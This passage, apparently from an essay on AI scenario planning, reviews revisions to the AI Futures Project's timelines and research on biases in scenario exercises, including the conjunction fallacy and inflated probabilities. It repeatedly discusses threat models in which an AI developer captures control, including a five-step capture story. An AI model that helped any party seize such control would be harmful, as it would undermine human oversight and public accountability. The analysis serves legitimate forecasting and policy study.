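Most of the qualitative predictions held up, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. For anyone worried about capture, though, the AI Futures Project's most important error was one that rescaling the dates can't correct. The race was much closer than in the story. A later review found another error of this kind. In the story, China merges its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen.

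*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known essay that predicted AGI by 2027. As a useful safeguard, it specifies in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. The essay's clearest miss was its prediction that open models would fade, which is also relevant to the scenario of capture by one developer.

### How the forecasts changed

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved a long way in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tracks his median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every mental task, meaning the date by which he thought there was a 50% chance of such AI. His median was 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared and the end of 2030 by January 2026. His most likely single year when *AI 2027* appeared was 2027. The median was later because such AI might arrive much later than expected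 but not much earlier. Several newspapers confused the two and presented the change as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027.

In April, the AI Futures Project moved its medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than it expected (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, the group had added two ways of estimating when AI would automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Both gave dates close to those from the original method. The group also raised its estimate of the pace of progress to 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

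METR's report then caused a much bigger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. They now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

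Publishing the old forecasts beside the new ones lets readers see how unstable the forecasts are, and the group was right to look for faults in its model as well as moving its dates. But the November revision relies heavily on one investigation, much of whose evidence is redacted, and METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Another shift of a year or more in the dates would not be surprising, so a plan shouldn't depend on any one of them.

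### When to drop a scenario and when to add one

Planners should drop a scenario when it no longer affects what they would do, not just because it is unlikely. Suppose that keeping a few testers who could recognise a secret chip workshop lowers the plan's score by 1 point in every future but prevents a 50-point loss in a retreat. The testers are worth keeping as long as the chance of a retreat is above 2%, even if many people use AI today.

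Often a scenario needs a new starting point rather than to be discarded entirely. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. That is a good reason to discard a scenario in which AI plateaus at its 2025 level, but AI could still plateau at its 2027 level.

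Planners need a new scenario when something happens that every existing one made very unlikely, or when the evidence keeps fitting none of them well. One candidate, suggested by the debates about unreleased models, is a future in which several evenly matched companies keep their best systems private. It differs from the single-developer future because no one company is in control, but the public has only weaker AI. The testing rule might work better here than against one company, since rivals would have reasons to report one another, unless they had agreed to keep quiet.

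Another candidate is a government takeover of AI companies, which a reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post said was missing from Plan A. The reader cited the Defense Production Act as a legal basis, and Prohibition as proof that American politics can produce drastic measures. A takeover meant to prevent capture by one developer might give a president the power that people had feared a chief executive would hold.

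The Government Office for Science reissued its scenarios about a year after the first edition, while the AI Futures Project aims to update its forecasts every quarter. In November, the group needed to move faster than that and published a revision within five days of METR's report. Officials could combine a quarterly review with a rule that certain signs trigger an immediate one. They should also keep every old version, with its signs and thresholds, so that people can later check which signs were useful warnings.

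## How scenario exercises mislead, and what experiments show

The officials can keep their old scenarios to find out which warning signs were useful, but not whether writing scenarios improved their judgement. Researchers have tested scenario writing directly, mostly on students, with mixed results. A vivid story can make an unlikely future seem likely, and publishing it can change how people behave.

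### Why detail is persuasive

Adding events to a story makes it less likely to come true, but people often judge the longer story to be more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described an imaginary woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken, and was deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and thought people were judging how well each statement matched Linda's description instead of how probable it was.

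When the shorter statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, 57% of students still rated the longer one as more likely. So the error isn't fully explained by students taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Asking students which statement they would bet on reduced the error rate to 56%. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, it was 36%.

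Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, so mentioning an invasion made the break seem more than three times as likely. Each forecaster saw only one version, so a misleading comparison between the two can't explain the result. The invasion apparently gave people a reason for the break that they hadn't thought of.

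Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is possible, but thought them a poor way to estimate probabilities. Their experiments also suggest a remedy. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When students were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only about 25% made this mistake. Planners can likewise imagine 100 possible worlds and count how many contain each event.

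### Five steps at 70% each

Here is a short story about capture by one developer. Each step has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have.

| Step | Chance that the story has come true so far |
|---|---|
| One company's AI makes its research several times as fast | 70% |
| The company keeps its best system private | 49% |
| No rival catches up within a year | 34% |
| The army comes to depend on the company's AI | 24% |
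| The company defies a court and gets away with it | 17% |

If each of the five steps has a 70% chance, the chance of reaching the ending by this route is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, though someone who finds every step reasonable could easily think the ending is likely. The result is sensitive to the guess for each step, rising to 59% if each has a 90% chance and falling to 3% if each has a 50% chance.

Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can mislead too. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Giving him a 50% chance at each produced an overall chance of about 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who survives the first few stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later ones should rise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,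 calls the mistake of ignoring this the multiple-stage fallacy. People also commonly commit it by forgetting that there may be more than one way to reach the ending. For example, a company could capture control without the army's help. Planners should compare the product with a direct estimate of the chance of reaching the ending by any route.

Stories about success have the same weakness as stories about disaster. If a plan needs ten safeguards and each has an independent 95% chance of working, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fail. A story in which all ten work is easy to follow, and no single failure seems likely enough to write about.

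### Probabilities that add up to 158%

Planners write several scenarios partly to keep one story from dominating their thinking. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how this affected political experts by having them imagine various futures for Canada, including its disintegration, and for the Japanese economy. According to Econlib's summary (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%.

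The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, so their forecasts got worse. The most affected were specialists Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily. Foxes had generally forecast better than hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big theory, but the hedgehogs avoided this error because they dismissed the odder stories.

Canada came close to breaking up in 1995, when 49.4% of voters in Quebec supported sovereignty, so the higher probabilities may have been less foolish than they look. Their total of 158% is still impossible. Each story drew attention to one way events could go, and people seem not to have lowered their estimates for the others.

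When a team's probabilities add up to more than 100%, scaling them all down may not be enough to correct them. Suppose a team gives retreat, capture and lockdown a 20% chance each, with 40% left for everything else. It then writes five separate stories about capture and gives each one 10%, which raises capture to 50% and the total to 130%. Dividing everything by 1.3 brings the total back to 100% but leaves capture at 38%, nearly double the original estimate, only because the team wrote more stories about it. It would be better to set a total for each future first and then divide it among the stories. If the team discovers a new route to capture while writing a story, it may have good reason to raise capture's total, but it should say which other futures have become less likely.

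### Experiments with students

When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, they tend to make it too narrow. In 1993, the management scholar Paul Schoemaker published two experiments on whether scenarios would widen such ranges. His subjects, MBA students forecasting things like profit margins and market shares, gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. Stories make unusual outcomes seem likelier than they are, which helps people who were too sure of the usual ones.

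The same effect could explain Tetlock's result. The effect would help a manager who can imagine only one future, but harm an expert who already takes many futures seriously.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite when they asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts five decades ahead, on subjects such as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who used scenarios became more confident than a control group. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) gives two possible reasons why the results differ: Schoemaker's experiments had no control group, and his students knew more about what they were forecasting.

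In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied a different bias, framing. People often choose differently when someone describes the same facts in another way, such as an operation that 90% of patients survive and one that kills 10%. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias. It also raised the students' ratings of their own decisions more than traditional planning tools did, though they may only have felt better about those decisions.

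### Experiments with practitioners

Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing what to build over the next 30 years. The participants included owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners, and they knew that the agencies would use their advice. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three or four scenarios, while balancing the kinds of organisation in each group. In the morning, each group discussed its own scenario, and its members divided 100 points among the proposed investments. In the afternoon, everyone heard how the investments had fared in all the scenarios.

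Comparing the experts' recommendations before and after the first two workshops gave these results.

| | State transport department | Ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| Investments considered | 16 | 15 |
| Pairs of judgements compared | 343 | 285 |
| Judgements that changed in advice or confidence | 55% | 69% |
| Overall change in confidence | No significant change | Virtually none (0.811 to 0.814) |

The scenarios changed many opinions but not people's average confidence. At the transport department, the share of judgements supporting the investments fell from 80% to 73%. After seeing several scenarios, the experts also preferred more flexible ways of making particular investments, which is one of the main things scenario planning is meant to encourage.

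The morning results are more worrying, because experts who had worked with only one scenario tended to favour whatever would be useful in it. Advice about a port that would last for decades therefore depended partly on which scenario an expert had been randomly assigned. The effect also depended on how confident the expert had been beforehand. Officials who read only the lockdown scenario would probably make the same mistake, and the simplest precaution is to show everyone all the scenarios before anyone votes.

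The workshops had no control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice, so some opinions might have changed after a day of ordinary discussion without scenarios. The researchers also didn't try to find out whether the new opinions were better, since the results of the investments would take decades to appear. They mention an earlier study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits, but successful companies may have more time and money for planning.

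*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts by asking people to recommend a way of managing a fishery, using software that presented the uncertainty in one form or the other. People who saw scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the range of possible conditions, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. This is evidence that scenarios help people find robust plans, at least when someone has already worked out what each plan would do.

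### Training forecasters

The best test of accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence agencies sponsored. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers randomly assigned participants to 45 minutes of either scenario training or probability training, or to no training. Scenario training taught people to think of more possible futures. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. All three groups then forecast world events for most of a year.

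Scenario training improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more. In the first week of a question, people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. The tournament's version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. But among people working in teams, those with scenario training did slightly worse in a question's last week than those with no training.

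This doesn't necessarily conflict with Tetlock's earlier finding. He was one of the researchers, and the training addressed the problem he had found by warning people against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so the result is only weak evidence about forecasts for 2035.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of probability training improved forecasting accuracy by 6–11% in each of four years of tournaments. The officials could easily fit that training in before a scenario workshop.

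### Briefings and AI-written scenarios

Whoever chooses the briefing papers can influence the scenarios a workshop produces. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which a true but one-sided account of the business environment greatly changed the scenarios that managers, executives and postgraduates developed. A team can check for this by giving two groups different briefings. If only the group that read about chip smuggling writes about a lockdown, the briefing may have mattered more than the evidence.

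An AI model can now write a hundred scenarios in an afternoon, and whoever writes its instructions has the same influence. Scenarios from one model may also share assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence. If Tetlock's result carries over, reading all hundred could inflate a team's probability estimates even more than writing a few.

Research on AI in scenario planning has mostly tested forecasts, because researchers can score them. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites a study in which people forecast 23% more accurately with a language model as an assistant. Models in 2026 are much stronger, but better forecasts don't necessarily mean better scenarios. Until researchers have properly tested AI-written scenarios, it is safer for people to record their own probabilities first and then use AI to look for contradictions, missing futures and ways that each scenario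 could fail.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Many scenario planners refuse to say how likely their scenarios are. One reason is that some probabilities may be impossible to calculate. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war or of a given copper price in 20 years, and the same is arguably true of an AI company capturing control. Another reason, which Schwartz warned about, is that once scenarios have probabilities, people tend to plan for the most likely one and ignore the rest, which defeats the purpose of writing several.

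Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) defend assigning probabilities to unique events. Every event is unique in some way, and whether it has precedents depends on what we compare it with. No company has used AI to seize control, but companies have defied governments and armies have overthrown them. In forecasting tournaments, some people are consistently better than others at estimating the probabilities of such events, which would be hard to explain if those probabilities were meaningless.

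Climate scientists argued in 2001 about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions without saying how likely any of them was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers would then guess the probabilities themselves, with less knowledge than the scientists had. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on human choices, so nobody could give them probabilities as scientists do for physical quantities.

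Later events support Schneider. The scenarios were published without probabilities, but many researchers still came to treat one as the most likely. They described RCP8.5, a pathway with very high emissions, as "business as usual", although its designers had meant it to represent the high end of the range. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this in *Nature* in 2020.

Planners who have to choose a plan can't avoid judging how likely each future is. Giving three futures equal weight is a judgement about probability, and so is leaving out a fourth. But they don't need a precise figure. The team choosing between a verified slowdown and wide release only had to decide whether the chance of a retreat was above or below one in three. If its members' estimates run from 10% to 50%, probabilities won't settle the choice, and the team can look for a plan that works acceptably whether or not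 a retreat happens.

The team should assign a probability to a broad type of future rather than to a detailed story, which is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. For example, people can forecast and later score the statement "One company can decide who may use the strongest AI in January 2035." To meet Schwartz's objection, the team can test its plan in every future before anyone reveals the probabilities.

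### Stories that bring about what they describe

A false belief that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Pérez-Ortiz warns that forecasts could fulfil themselves in the same way if decision-makers act on them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that predictions about AI can also defeat themselves. If enough people expect AI to surpass them, they may organise to prevent it.

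Stories about arms races are especially likely to be self-fulfilling, because each side has a reason to speed up if it thinks the other will. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By 1961, American intelligence had found only a handful. The United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own force.

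*AI 2027* could contribute to a race in the same way. Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. He may well have thought so already, so his answer isn't evidence that the scenario changed his mind. But it shows how a scenario meant to warn about a race can leave a reader worried mainly about losing it.

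The best defence of publishing is that a warning can work only if people hear it. A writer can reduce the danger by identifying a decision that would stop the race and describing what happens if leaders make it. The AI Futures Project did this in Plan A, where the two countries make a deal. Writers should also say whether their probabilities assume that nobody heeds the warning, because otherwise a successful warning will look like a bad forecast.

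### "Lock Step"

Readers can also mistake a scenario for a plan. In May 2010, the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, and Schwartz's Global Business Network published *Scenarios for the Future of Technology and International Development*. They defined each scenario by how closely countries would cooperate politically and economically and how well societies would adapt to change. They called the scenario with close cooperation and poor adaptation "Lock Step".

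The scenario begins with a pandemic in 2012. A flu virus from wild geese infects nearly 20% of the world's population and kills 8 million people in seven months, most of them healthy young adults. China does better than other countries because it quickly imposes a quarantine and closes its borders. Governments elsewhere require masks and check people's temperatures at railway stations and supermarkets. They keep their new powers after the pandemic ends and introduce biometric identity cards. At first people willingly give up some privacy in return for safety, but by 2025 they are growing tired of the controls.

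When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, people on social media presented "Lock Step" as proof that the foundation had planned it. The scenario's masks and border closures are strikingly similar to what happened, but public health experts had expected such measures in any severe pandemic, and some governments had used them against SARS in 2003. Other details of the scenario don't match, since COVID-19 was caused by a coronavirus and mostly killed older people.

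The rest of the document makes the theory harder to believe. It has three other scenarios, which contradict "Lock Step" and one another. In "Hack Attack", a bomb kills 13,000 people at the 2012 Olympics, and governments lose control instead of gaining it. The introduction also explains that scenarios are not predictions. People who saw only a few paragraphs on social media would not have known this.

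A disclaimer at the front of a report evidently isn't enough. Planners could state the purpose of the exercise and mention the alternatives on the first page of each scenario, so that anyone who copies one scenario also copies the explanation. This might help a worried reader, though it won't persuade a determined conspiracy theorist. The officials with the testing rule should expect this problem, because a government document describing how a lockdown might begin would look suspicious out of context.

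### People who fight back

Jedlička argues that many AI scenarios treat society as too passive. He criticises two 2025 accounts, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the other by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which AI gradually weakens people's control over their economies and governments. In his reading, both describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but none that slows it down. People have resisted technology in the past. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to produce similar conflicts, perhaps between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost their jobs to it. He uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which people react to the expected arrival of very advanced AI strongly enough to redirect its development.

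Defenders of the gradual accounts can reply that resistance often fails. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use. Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolt and expect security forces equipped with AI to suppress it. Jedlička thinks they give this too little attention. He concedes that he has not turned his list of social mechanisms into a procedure for writing scenarios.

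Planners could ask at each step of a story who stands to lose and what those people could do about it. Adding a rebellion to every story wouldn't help much, since it would be one more detail that might not happen. In the five-step story, engineers could leak the company's secrets when it keeps its best system private, and voters could object when the army becomes dependent on the company. If the team didn't consider these reactions, 70% may be too high for those steps.

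### Whose politics is in the story?

People who tell different stories about AI also tend to want different policies. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues for halting work on superintelligence. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* predicts abundance if markets are left alone. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harm AI already does, wants affected communities to decide what gets built, if anything. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each text treats the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its preferred remedy, and so narrows the choice of policies.

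They see signs of such thinking in government. A 2025 order by President Trump, for example, presented AI as a contest for global leadership, which makes regulation look like an obstacle. But they admit they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers. Politicians could also be choosing whichever story suits a policy they already want.

One text from each camp is a small sample, and the charge that these writers think the future is fixed seems overstated. The institute is calling for a halt because it thinks people could still achieve one. The politics of a warning also don't show whether it is true. Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer that governments watch what AI does in practice and adjust the rules. That is sensible for software that unfairly rejects job applicants, because officials can find and correct the fault, but it is much less useful against a company that may be impossible to remove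 once it has taken control.

Their comparison is still a good reason to ask which policy each scenario favours. Strong regulators look necessary in the capture scenario but dangerous in the lockdown scenario. A team could therefore ask the member who most favours regulation to write the lockdown scenario, and the member who most distrusts governments to write the capture scenario.
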